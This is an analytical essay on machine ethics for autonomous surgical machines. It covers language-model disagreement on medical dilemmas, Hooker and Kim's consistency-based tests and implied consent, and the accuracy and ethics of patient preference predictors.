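Different models often give different answers to the same dilemma. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) had five models answer yes or no to 60 short dilemmas, three times each. On average, any two models agreed 79 per cent of the time, or 0.55 on a 0-to-1 scale that corrects for chance. Llama-3-8B, a small and old model, approved the proposed action in 17 per cent of its answers, and the other four did so in 39 to 44 per cent. Even so, the models typically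 rated their own certainty between 0.75 and 0.95. Half of the scenarios were no longer than 18 words. The researchers did not define right answers, so the study measures disagreement rather than error.

This is relevant to Iserson's idea of having a second program check the first. Two models that disagree about one case in five could at least flag some doubtful cases for a human to review. At a roadside post with no human reviewer, someone would have to decide in advance which model to follow.

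### Conflicting results

Other tests seem to contradict Chandak and colleagues. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) reports that most models handle autonomy and justice well and do worst on beneficence, often putting fairness or the patient's wishes ahead of the best medical outcome. Models with extra medical training did better on beneficence. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) finds that models mostly favour justice in its 208 invented cases.

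PrinciplismQA marks the quality of answers, including answers to knowledge questions, while Chandak and colleagues infer priorities from forced choices. The difference matters because a model can explain patient autonomy well and still choose against it. The rare disease study also found that the models' priorities shifted with the role they were given. They leaned towards justice when a committee was to make the decision, and towards autonomy and beneficence when an individual or a team was to make it. The role affected their priorities more than clinical facts about the patient did. A patient's right to refuse surgery should not depend on which role a programmer gives the model.

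Builders might try to set a program's priorities by giving it a written ethical policy. *MedConstBench* (2026) describes a way to test this on models small enough to run on local computers, the kind a medical post with no network connection would need. Each model gets one of three policies, or none, and other models mark its answers from 0 to 2 on 12 criteria, three for each of four ethical principles. Builders should look at the marks for each principle separately, because an answer that got zero for autonomy and full marks for everything else would still score 18 out of 24.

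Most of these results will soon be out of date, since developers have already replaced many of the models. MedEthEx's first clause gave a fully autonomous refusal priority over any benefit, while METHAD had to be retrained before it reliably did the same. A safer design would put a fixed rule like MedEthEx's outside the language model, so that once someone has established that a capable patient refuses, no prediction of benefit can start the operation. The model could still help to find the refusal, for instance by translating a card like Malette's from French.

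## A rule of implied consent derived from consistency

A rule that puts a capable patient's refusal above any predicted benefit still needs a justification. MedEthEx took its rule from the verdicts of a few ethicists. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University instead try to derive rules for machines from consistency. They start from the premise that a reason that justifies an act for one person justifies it for anyone to whom the reason applies.

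### Two complaints about the duty programs

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) criticises the Andersons' programs for relying on intuition. It argues that an ethicist's intuition is not an argument, and that experiments show irrelevant details of a case can sway people's intuitions. It adds that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else, though a footnote admits that the review it cites compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites experiments that did test ethicists' intuitions and found similar biases. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) adds that the Andersons may be assuming that experts are usually right. Anyone checking that assumption would need to know what is right without asking the experts, and could then program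 the machine with that knowledge directly.

Hooker and Kim also think the programs misunderstand autonomy. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed for fraud because it will please ten thousand shareholders. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the program must score the wrong to the manager at −10,001 to rule out the jailing, whereas −2 would be enough with only one shareholder. This is a good objection to a program that adds up scores, as JEREMY does, but not to MedEthEx, whose rule lets a large enough lead on autonomy decide a case by itself.

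Their other example is harder to answer. A patient refuses a pill that would make her a little more comfortable, and a care robot has to decide whether to tell a supervisor. The Andersons scored telling as a violation of her autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that telling does not stop her from doing anything she planned to do. She may want nobody to know, but that wish does not count as a plan. If the report would make her lose a privilege she planned to use, it would violate her autonomy, unless she had given informed consent to such reports when she moved in.

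### Action plans and the tests they must pass

An action plan joins reasons to an act, in the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Hooker and Kim write it as

C ⇒ A

where C is the list of reasons, A is the act, and ⇒ means that the agent takes the reasons to be sufficient for the act. For now they treat the programmer as the agent, and ask whether she can ethically give the machine that rule.

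The plan has to be as general as the agent's real reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If he would also use it when late to collect his children, his real plan is to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time and he can get away with it. Without this requirement, anyone could pass the tests by adding irrelevant details. A hospital's plan to let a machine operate without asking the patient "on Tuesdays, in bed 9" could pass because little would change if every hospital copied it.

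The generalisation test allows an agent a to adopt a plan only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

- C(a) means that the reasons apply to a, and A(a) means that a does the act.
- ∧ means "and".
- ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) means that every agent x has the same plan.
- P(S) means that S is physically possible.
- ◇S means that a can rationally believe S, while □S means that rationality requires a to believe S.

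An agent must be able to believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted as she does. A surgeon fails this test if she falsely tells her patient Ruth that the robot only holds the camera, in order to keep Ruth from refusing. If every surgeon lied for that reason, patients would stop believing surgeons, and the lie would no longer work.

*Case Study* (2020), a paper on language technology, treats passing a version of this test as enough to make an act ethical. Hooker and Kim more sensibly claim only that passing is necessary. A plan to operate on unconscious people for practice might pass, since surgeons would still have unconscious people to practise on if they all did it.

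The autonomy test is meant to rule out such a plan. Suppose b has an ethical plan of his own, C₂ ⇒ A₂. Then a's plan C₁ ⇒ A₁ violates b's autonomy if

□P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(b) ) ∧ □( A₁(a) ↪ ¬A₂(b) )

Here ¬ means "not" and ↪ means "interferes so as to bring about". Rationality must require a to believe that the two sets of reasons could apply together and that a's act would prevent b's act.

Hooker and Kim illustrate this with someone who intends to cross the road to a bus stop if no car is coming. A passer-by violates her autonomy if he drags her back from an empty road, but not if he drags her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed, because then his reason (a car is coming) and hers (no car is coming) cannot both be true. Mill said much the same about the man on the unsafe bridge.

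The argument for the autonomy test is that someone who thwarts another person's plan for some reason must accept that others could thwart his own plans for the same reason. He would then contradict himself by deciding not to do what he decides to do. This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because two shoppers racing for the last loaf can each admit, without contradicting himself, that the other has the same reason to get there first.

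Finally, a utility test requires the agent to choose, from the plans that pass the other two tests, one that she can rationally believe will produce at least as much total welfare as any other.

### The principle of implied consent

Hooker's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) adds a principle for acts that do interfere with someone's plans. The title uses "autonomous" to mean acting on coherent reasons, not working without supervision. Under this principle, interference does not violate a person's autonomy if the person implicitly consents to it and giving that consent is itself a coherent action plan. A person implicitly consents if rationality requires us to attribute to them an intention to interfere with the same plan in the same circumstances.

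Hooker's example is a burglar who is wrecking a house. Tying him up stops the damage, but it also stops him from doing many innocent things, which Hooker calls overkill. The owner can still tie him up without violating his autonomy if she must believe that he would do the same to her if she were wrecking his house. Hooker warns that this doesn't allow people to treat others however those others would treat them, because the act may still be wrong for other reasons.

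Hooker does not apply the principle to patients, but his tests can be extended to them. Suppose the builders of the roadside machine adopt a plan to have it operate if a patient is bleeding to death, no surgeon can help in time, and a proper search has found no refusal.

**The cyclist, unconscious and with no known wishes**

1. If every builder adopted the plan, people would still bleed and operations would still save them. The plan passes the generalisation test.
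2. The cyclist presumably planned to ride home and go to work on Monday. The operation makes those plans possible. He might also plan to live without ever having surgery, but nothing requires the builders to believe so. The plan passes the autonomy test.
3. If trials have shown that the machine improves his chances, operating produces more expected welfare than leaving him. The machine should operate.

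Implied consent is not needed in this case. It would be needed if the operation were certain to spoil one of the patient's plans, such as a race next month. The machine's builders would then have to show that the patient would spoil a stranger's race to save the stranger's life.

**Georgette Malette, unconscious and carrying a card that refuses blood**

1. Her plan is to do without blood, even if she needs it to survive, because her faith forbids it. Others with her beliefs could all do the same without undermining her reasons, and it stops nobody else from acting. She believes that blood would cost her eternal life, so she can also think that refusing it is best.
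2. Suppose the machine's rule is to transfuse anyone who is dying of blood loss. The reasons for the rule and for her plan hold together, and a transfusion makes it impossible for her to do without blood. The rule violates her autonomy.
3. For implied consent, she would have to be willing to transfuse another Witness who carried such a card. Nothing suggests that she would.
4. The utility test compares only plans that have passed the other tests, so the years of life she might gain cannot rescue the rule. The machine must withhold blood.

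**A delirious man who thinks the machine is a burglar in his home**

1. His plan is to fight off the machine if it is a burglar.
2. The builders' plan applies only if it is a surgical machine treating him. Both cannot be true, so operating does not interfere with his plan, just as pulling someone away from an unseen car does not.
3. Restraining him may interfere with other things he is trying to do, such as phoning his wife. Implied consent covers this if the builders must believe that he would restrain a delirious stranger to save the stranger's life.
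4. If no earlier refusal turns up and the operation is likely to help, the machine may operate, with no more force than it needs.

### Refusals the theory fails to protect

These verdicts agree with the usual medical view, but the reasoning about the delirious man permits too much because it depends on his false belief and doesn't consider his capacity. A capable patient who refuses an urgent operation because he has misunderstood one medical fact also has a plan whose condition is false, so the machine could operate on him, which no doctor may do. To avoid this result, Hooker and Kim would need to add that a capable person's refusal stands even if it rests on a mistake.

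Patients who cannot explain themselves are also at risk. Hooker and Kim say that interfering with a person's behaviour does not violate autonomy if the person has no coherent rationale for that behaviour, even if they have simply not formulated one. The rationale need not be good. Appel's patients, who have firm preferences that they can't justify to a doctor, could therefore lose their protection.

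A refusal can also lose protection because it sacrifices too much welfare. In Hooker and Kim's theory, an unethical plan is not really an action plan, so anyone may block it without violating autonomy. Kim and colleagues state that a plan can be unethical because it fails the utility test. A father of three who refuses the roadside machine merely because he dislikes machines can hardly believe that his refusal maximises everyone's welfare. The theory would let the machine operate on him, which is hard paternalism. The obvious repair is to drop the utility test when deciding whether a patient's refusal counts.

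Because the theory protects only plans of action, it also has trouble explaining what is wrong with an intimate examination of an anaesthetised woman who never finds out. The examination need not prevent her from doing anything. Hooker could say that it fails the generalisation test, because patients would learn of the practice if every doctor did it. But the examination wrongs her whether or not patients would learn of the practice.

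### Whether implied consent is consent

There seems to be no published critique of Hooker's principle, but philosophers have long argued about a close relative, hypothetical consent. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out two objections to it. First, consent is a power that takes effect only when a person uses it, so the fact that someone would have consented does not help to justify acting without their consent. Second, if an unconscious patient would accept a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

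Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent can still matter. It may matter only that the patient would agree, whether out of fear of death, love of her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. He compares two unconscious patients who would refuse blood if they were awake, one out of deep religious commitment and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may transfuse the frightened man, but transfusing the believer is at least more troubling because it overrides a commitment central to who she is. He concludes that hypothetical consent can help ensure that people's treatment fits their deepest commitments, but cannot replace their right to decide.

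Hooker's implied consent is hypothetical in the cyclist's case, since the cyclist has decided nothing about the operation. Even with the appeal to consistency, the builders still have to predict what he would do if he were the rescuer. If 97 per cent of people would operate, the builders can be fairly confident that he would too, but it is doubtful that rationality requires them to believe he would, as Hooker's definition demands.

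Reversing the roles has one advantage over asking what the patient would say, which is that it distinguishes between the two patients, much as Enoch does. The man who fears needles would probably transfuse someone else with the same fear, while the believer would not transfuse a fellow believer.

The rule fails when people treat others differently from how they want to be treated themselves. A surgeon might repeatedly transfuse patients who carry cards refusing blood, then sign such a card herself. By Hooker's definition, she has implicitly consented to a transfusion. She may be a hypocrite, but she has refused blood, and her past conduct doesn't give anyone permission to override her refusal.

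The principle barely appears in Hooker and Kim's later work. A later version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) replaces it with a principle of informed consent and gives a surgical example. A patient who plans to travel next month signs a release allowing a robot to operate on him despite the risk of complications. His plan becomes "travel if there are no complications", so the robot does not interfere with it if complications keep him at home. Kim and colleagues (2021) mention implied consent once, as something that can make coercion ethical, but do not explain it.

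The 2021 paper also revises the autonomy test. Two plans are now consistent if

◇P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬□P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

where C′ ⇒ A′ is b's plan and ∨ means "or". It is enough that a can rationally believe that both acts could happen, or that their reasons could not hold together. This avoids the undefined idea of "interfering", but it gives little protection against risk. In the paper's own example, a driver may brake sharply in front of another car because the other driver could escape injury, even if that is improbable. A clumsy surgical machine would likewise pass as long as its patient might survive. Only the utility test could stop it.

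### Who writes down the reasons

Hooker and Kim have humans identify the action plans, and say that their method needs human judgement "only in matters of fact". But the wording of a plan can decide the verdict. If a programmer records Malette's plan as "refuse blood when asked", a transfusion does not interfere with it, because she has already refused. If he records it as "live without taking blood", a transfusion defeats it. The second wording is plainly right, but the programmer must understand what refusals are for to see that.

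The machine's reasons can be just as hard to write down. Hooker and Kim regard a neural network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. They suggest treating "the network recommends this" as the condition of a plan, then investigating what would happen if every machine followed the network. For a surgical robot, that would take extensive trials. Kim and colleagues would use explicit rules for ethically important decisions and machine learning to help check the facts.

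Under the autonomy test, builders can benefit from ignorance when their machine cannot infer a patient's reasons. A plan violates autonomy only if rationality requires the builders to believe that it interferes, and they need not believe in a refusal that the machine never checked for. The builders' plan above therefore includes a proper search. If the search finds nothing and the patient is unconscious, the machine may go ahead on the same terms as for the cyclist. If he is awake and says no but nobody can find out why, the usual presumption of capacity applies, and the machine should treat his "no" as a plan to keep his body closed.

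## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

When a search finds no refusal and there is time to ask someone, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. The surrogate should decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. This requires predicting the patient's choice, and surrogates are often wrong. Bioethicists have proposed programs called preference predictors to help surrogates. A machine that treats unconscious patients by itself could in principle run such a program and act on the result.

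### How often surrogates are right

Researchers test surrogates on hypothetical illnesses because an unconscious patient can't confirm whether a surrogate has predicted her wishes correctly. A person who can make her own medical decisions reads a scenario and says which treatments she would want. Her surrogate reads the same scenario and predicts her answers without seeing them. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of predictions that match her answers. In one scenario, a major stroke leaves the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine. After a few months she is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

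*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a systematic review, pooled 16 studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers, adds that several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates.

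Surrogates predict better than chance, which would give 50 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question. Their accuracy in hospitals may well be lower than in the studies, because a frightened relative at a bedside has more to take in than a volunteer filling in a questionnaire. On the other hand, people do not always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect surrogate would score below 100 per cent.

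### Predicting from group data

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule based on opinion surveys could match surrogates. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise predicts that she refuses. They ran it on those scenarios from the review that it could handle. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent. (Surrogates beat their usual 68 per cent here, probably because the selected scenarios were easier.)

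Relatives who had known the patient for years predicted the patient's choices no better, on average, than a rule based only on prognosis. The comparison slightly favors the rule, since many scenarios gave no figures and the researchers had it predict refusal whenever the outlook sounded bad. But the result is still a problem for anyone who defends surrogates on the ground that they know the patient.

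Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP or P3). They proposed surveying a large, representative sample of the public about treatment in various situations and recording each person's age, gender, insurance status and so on. A program would then look for correlations between these characteristics and the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues had already described how a doctor might use such a program. A 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, and nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. The doctor enters his details and learns that, say, 90 per cent of similar men would refuse them.

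Critics object that predicting a patient's choice from data about similar people treats the patient merely as a member of a group. Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, compares it to sentencing an offender partly by how often people of his race reoffend. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, he argues that a decision about resuscitating someone should rest only on what disposes that particular person to want or not want resuscitation. Stephen John argues that doctors should use only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered.

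The sentencing comparison seems too harsh. A court that uses group statistics may lock a man up against his will for what other people did, whereas a doctor who uses them is trying to give the patient what he wants, and the patient may not care how the doctor finds that out. Surrogates also rely on group knowledge when they don't know what the patient would choose ("most people his age wouldn't want this"). The emergency exception relies on what most people would accept, so if using group evidence always wronged the individual, it would be wrong to treat the unconscious cyclist.

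The objection is much more convincing for people with unusual views. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal for everybody is right about those people and always wrong about the rest, whose sisters or husbands might have known what they wanted. Many of the rest may share a religion or culture, but more detailed demographic data would help only with those whose views correlate with something the survey recorded.

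### Predicting from personal data

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to the critics in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing the P4, a predictor that learns from the patient's own words. They begin with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want the feeding to continue. A P3 might indicate that most young women like her would not want it to, while a P4 might infer from her own writing that she probably would.

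Ideally, the data would be medical and come from the patient's health records, questionnaires, and choice experiments in which she weighed one treatment against another. The builders could add her emails, blog posts, social media activity, and purchase and browsing histories. They should get her permission or, if they can't, a surrogate's, and leave out anything she asked them not to use.

The model would be a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment of a sentence. The builders would then train it further (fine-tune it) on the patient's data so that its answers become more like hers. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by repeating the records more often during training. Staff could then describe her condition to the model and ask what she would want.

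The output would have three parts: which treatments the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her (for example, how much say her family should have), and how certain she is about each preference and how much it matters to her. The second part addresses a further criticism of the P3, that patients may care about how a decision is made as well as its result. For example, a woman might want her husband to decide for her even if he would guess her wishes wrongly and a program would guess them correctly.

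### What the tests have found

Nobody has published a test of a P4 in quite this form. The closest is a prototype by Starke and colleagues, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (NEJM AI, 2025). It uses survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict only whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One of the team's three models used only demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences.

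The researchers tested the models by fivefold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained the models on four, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The highest mean accuracy was 70.6 per cent. All three models did better than the participants' partners at the same task.

The predictor's advantage over the partners is more informative than its accuracy of 70.6 per cent, because the predictor and the partners answered the same question about the same people. The accuracy figure is hard to judge without knowing how participants' preferences were split. If 65 per cent wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65 per cent of the time. The article *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race for Px" to build ever more personal predictors, on the assumption that more detailed data will bring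 predictions closer to what patients want. So far, the most accurate of these predictors is only slightly more accurate than surrogates were in 2006.

Language models have produced mixed results. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 simulated patients. Given a sample of each patient's choices, the model predicted the rest with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. Accuracy was higher when the options differed more obviously. Simulated patients are probably easier to predict than real ones, who get tired and contradict themselves. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may be more accurate.

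Giving a model a handful of worked examples in this way is called few-shot prompting. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how people allocate donor kidneys, gives reason for caution about it. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82 per cent of the others, or 76 per cent in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. Choosing between two strangers is different from choosing for oneself, but the result suggests that language models can fail to use much of the information in a person's answers, and that another kind of program may predict patients' choices better.

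Some members of Earp's group are now developing a P4 in Singapore. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that takes a person through structured scenarios, learns how she ranks values such as longevity, comfort and independence, and shows which values each recommendation is based on. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. On its project page, the university does not report how many participants there were or whether they saw the system's answer before giving their own. People who see a plausible recommendation first may go along with it. Studies of surrogates avoid this problem by keeping the surrogates' predictions separate from the patients' answers.

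Some way of predicting these patients' choices is needed. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025), who also work on the problem in Singapore, point out that reliable human proxies are increasingly absent. Surrogates predict a patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time, but that doesn't help a patient who has no family to act as one.

### Can a language model do this at all?

The P4 proposal drew fifteen responses in the journal that published it, and more elsewhere. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the critics they know of.

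Sharadin argues that a language model's ability to predict text does not mean it can predict medical choices. Climate models also make predictions, but nobody would expect one to predict whether a patient wants dialysis. He adds that a model's answer can change with the politeness, punctuation or word choice of the question, and that fine-tuning can change which wording works best. If S's model answers yes to one phrasing and no to another, her doctors cannot tell which answer is its real prediction, or whether there is one.

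The climate comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people write about illness, dying and what they dread, and language models learn from what people write. The point about wording is more serious. Earp and colleagues reply that techniques exist to make answers more stable, that testing can show which prompts are reliable, and that people are also swayed by how a question is framed. They quote another contributor's advice to build the system and find out. Two of the sceptics, Starke and Jox, had worried that a fine-tuned model might revert to the majority view in its original training data. They then helped build the NEJM AI prototype, which avoids this particular problem because it is not a language model.

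Earp and colleagues also rely on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model simulate each person's answers to survey questions. They suggest that accuracy of "something like 85%" would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the study's 85 per cent is a ratio, so it doesn't show that a P4 would be right in 85 cases out of 100. The simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, the simulations would have been right only 68 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.80), which is also the surrogates' figure. The study may still be encouraging for the P4, because many survey questions offer more than two answers and so are harder to predict than a yes or no.

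### Nobody can check the answer

Earp and colleagues accept that no one can properly verify a prediction about what an incapacitated patient would choose. She can't be asked while she is incapacitated, and there may be no record of what she wanted. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she will never be able to say. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. They reply that every method has these problems, including asking the family, so it makes sense to compare methods on hypothetical scenarios. Researchers could also study people close to losing capacity, and compare predictions from older data with what those people say shortly before they lose it and after any recovery.

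That is a fair defence of testing a P4 against surrogates, but improving the program once hospitals are using it is harder. Patients who get unwanted treatment may wake up and complain, but those who die because the program wrongly predicted a refusal can't. If developers adjust the program in response to complaints, it will gradually learn to predict more refusals, and they won't be able to tell from the complaints that some of those predictions are wrong.

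Hospital records would not solve this. On a blog published by BMJ, a team that set out to build an aid for resuscitation decisions describes the difficulty of deciding whether to train the program on the resuscitation status patients had or the one they would have wanted. Hospitals record the status patients had, and a program trained on it would partly learn doctors' habits.

### Privacy and the family

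A P4 could need access to years of private messages. Critics ask who should see them, and whether the posts people write for an audience reveal what they would want on a ventilator. Earp and colleagues would ask the patient's permission in advance and run the model on a local computer, so that her data can stay in the building. On the second question, they point out that people also adjust what they say when they plan their care with relatives in the room, for instance by sounding more devout than they are.

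The local computer protects against leaks to outsiders, but the patient's family might still learn something she had kept from them for years, either from a prediction or from the message the program cites to support it. Her permission should therefore cover who may see the evidence as well as who may use it. The correspondence also includes messages from her friends, who have not been asked for their permission.

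Others fear that the P4 would damage relationships. A daughter who disagrees with the program's numerical prediction may feel that she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to use the P4 (unless the patient wanted it), that relatives and clinicians would stay responsible for the decision, and that a disagreement might help the daughter notice that she is following her own wishes instead of her father's. They also hope that a prediction would relieve surrogates who now feel that the decision rests on them alone. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers still thought that even an optional P4 could make surrogates feel obliged to use it. Earp and colleagues concede the risk and propose small, controlled trials to measure this pressure.

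In 2024 Earp's group thought that a P4 would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose record they described as close to chance. Surrogates' overall accuracy is higher than that, at 68 per cent, though Earp's group had in mind cases in which it is medically unclear what to do. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue instead that a program that overrules surrogates, or settles disputes between them, should demonstrably outperform them. Their argument is stronger, because even a husband who guesses wrongly is someone S chose to share her life with, and a program needs a clear advantage to justify setting him aside.

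### Unhelpful or unnecessary

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a P4 might sometimes be right and asks what it would add. If the patient once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read that message themselves, because fine-tuning strips away the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant to the decision, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. In Marchegiani's example, it might associate Chinese takeaways and horror films with refusing life support. The P4 is then effectively a P3, but it sounds like the patient, and her family may not be able to tell the difference.

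Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's data for relevant statements and present them word for word, with date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Relatives and doctors would decide what the statements together show about the patient's wishes.

The dilemma leaves out much of what people know about each other, which falls between an explicit statement and a taste in films. S may never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written two hundred messages about her grandmother's stroke, her faith, and how she hated needing help after a broken leg. No single message shows what she would choose, but together they might make one choice much more likely, and a program might weigh them better than a grieving husband can. Whether it would is an empirical question, and the kidney study suggests that a person's scattered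 choices can predict her other choices quite well.

Marchegiani is right that people should see quotations rather than a bare "82 per cent", because a family can examine a quotation and argue about it. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that would cite an email as the reason for its prediction. This would bring the two designs close together if the email existed and had actually led to the prediction, but language models sometimes invent both the sources they cite and the reasons they give.

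Several critics would rather spend the money on advance directives. Sharadin favours requiring people to complete one before they receive publicly subsidised care, except in emergencies. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have persuaded few people to write directives, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care match patients' goals. A compulsory form would certainly increase the number of directives, but people could fill it in carelessly, as they do when signing consent forms.

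### Acting on a prediction

Almost all of these replies assume that somebody will look at the prediction before anything happens to the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues did mention a more radical use, replacing the surrogate with the prediction. Even then, a doctor would carry out the treatment and could stop if something seemed wrong. A surgical machine that acts on its own prediction removes the doctor too, along with most of the safeguards that Earp and colleagues offer, including the family's right to ignore the program.

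A surrogate who hears that a patient is 62 per cent likely to want treatment can regard the odds as nearly even and look for better evidence, but a machine needs a cut-off probability for acting, which its builders have to choose. They also have to allow for how many patients would accept the treatment in general, because this greatly affects how useful a prediction is.

Suppose that, of a thousand patients like the cyclist, 970 would accept an operation and 30 would refuse, and that a predictor correctly predicts the choices of 70 per cent of each group. That is roughly the accuracy of today's prototypes.

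| | Would accept | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts acceptance | 679 | 9 |
| Program predicts refusal | 291 | 21 |

If the machine followed the program's predictions, it would not operate on 312 people, only 21 of whom would have wanted that. If, as assumed earlier, the operation raises the chance of survival by 35 percentage points, about 102 willing patients would die to spare those 21 an unwanted operation. Assuming that everyone accepts would be right 97 per cent of the time. Among two thousand such patients, even a predictor with 95 per cent accuracy would wrongly predict refusal for 97 willing people and correctly predict it for 57 unwilling ones.

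The predictor helps much more where opinion is evenly divided. If half of patients would accept a treatment and half would refuse it, the same 70 per cent accuracy raises the chance of doing what the patient wants from 50 to 70 per cent. But most of these decisions are like S's, about long-term feeding or ventilation, and can wait for days. That leaves time to find the patient's family, so there is no reason for a machine to decide alone. Preference predictors are therefore least useful in emergencies, when an unattended machine would most need them.

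Nobody knows who the cyclist is, so a P4 would have no data on him. A P3 could use what the machine's camera shows, perhaps that he is male, about 40 and white, but in England and Wales a decision-maker may not judge a patient's best interests merely from his age or appearance. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using preference predictors for best-interests decisions too. This would suit identified patients whose relatives can provide more information, but it would help the cyclist little.

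### Why an accurate prediction is not consent

Suppose a program can predict patients' choices with 99 per cent accuracy. Ruth, the gallbladder patient, is awake and waiting for her operation, and the program predicts that she would agree to have a robot remove any growth it finds. Her surgeon still has to ask her. A prediction is not consent, and almost everyone would think the surgeon wrong to skip asking, even if the prediction proved correct. The program is just as accurate when she is under anaesthetic, but nobody can ask her for a while. If the growth can wait until she wakes, the prediction does not give the robot permission to remove it.

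Critics of hypothetical consent point out that consent takes effect only when a person gives it. When Ruth consents to an operation, she also accepts the risks that her surgeon has described. If he has told her that a join in the bowel may leak, and it leaks although everyone was careful, she had chosen to take that risk. If the robot operated because a program predicted that she would take the risk, she never took it herself, and she can reasonably object that somebody else took it for her, even if the prediction was correct.

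Ruth can also attach conditions that no one thought to enter into the program. Asked about the growth, she might agree to the operation, but only after her daughter's wedding, or only if her own surgeon does it. The program predicts her answer only to the question its operators type in, so they choose the description of the operation that she is supposed to have accepted.

The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the P4 should estimate the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values, and Earp and colleagues chose the second. They would not withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient merely because a morbid fear of needles had made her refuse it when awake. This is sensible guidance for a surrogate, and close to what David Enoch says about the man who is afraid of needles. But it means that a P4 working exactly as intended, which its makers could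 describe as accurate, will sometimes recommend a treatment that the patient would have refused if asked. A capable patient is entitled to refuse out of fear, and a machine that treated the P4's output as her consent would override such refusals by design.

A predicted refusal is not a refusal either. Georgette Malette's card bound her doctor because she had written it. If a program had inferred from her emails that she was a Jehovah's Witness and would probably refuse blood, the doctor would have had a strong reason to ring her daughter. If he could reach nobody and she was dying, the inference alone would hardly have justified letting her die, because some churchgoers do not follow all their church's rules. An unattended machine in the same position should treat the patient and keep looking for evidence of what the patient wanted. Marchegiani's retriever is more useful for this search than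 a P4, because it might find an actual refusal in the patient's own words.

### Consenting to be predicted

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could use an advance directive to say whether a surrogate or a predictor should decide for them. A woman with no close relatives might prefer the predictor to a doctor she has never met. If she chooses it while she has capacity and knows roughly how often it is wrong, treatment that follows its prediction rests on consent she has given. She is then like a patient with an implanted defibrillator, who accepts in advance that the device will sometimes misread her heart rhythm.

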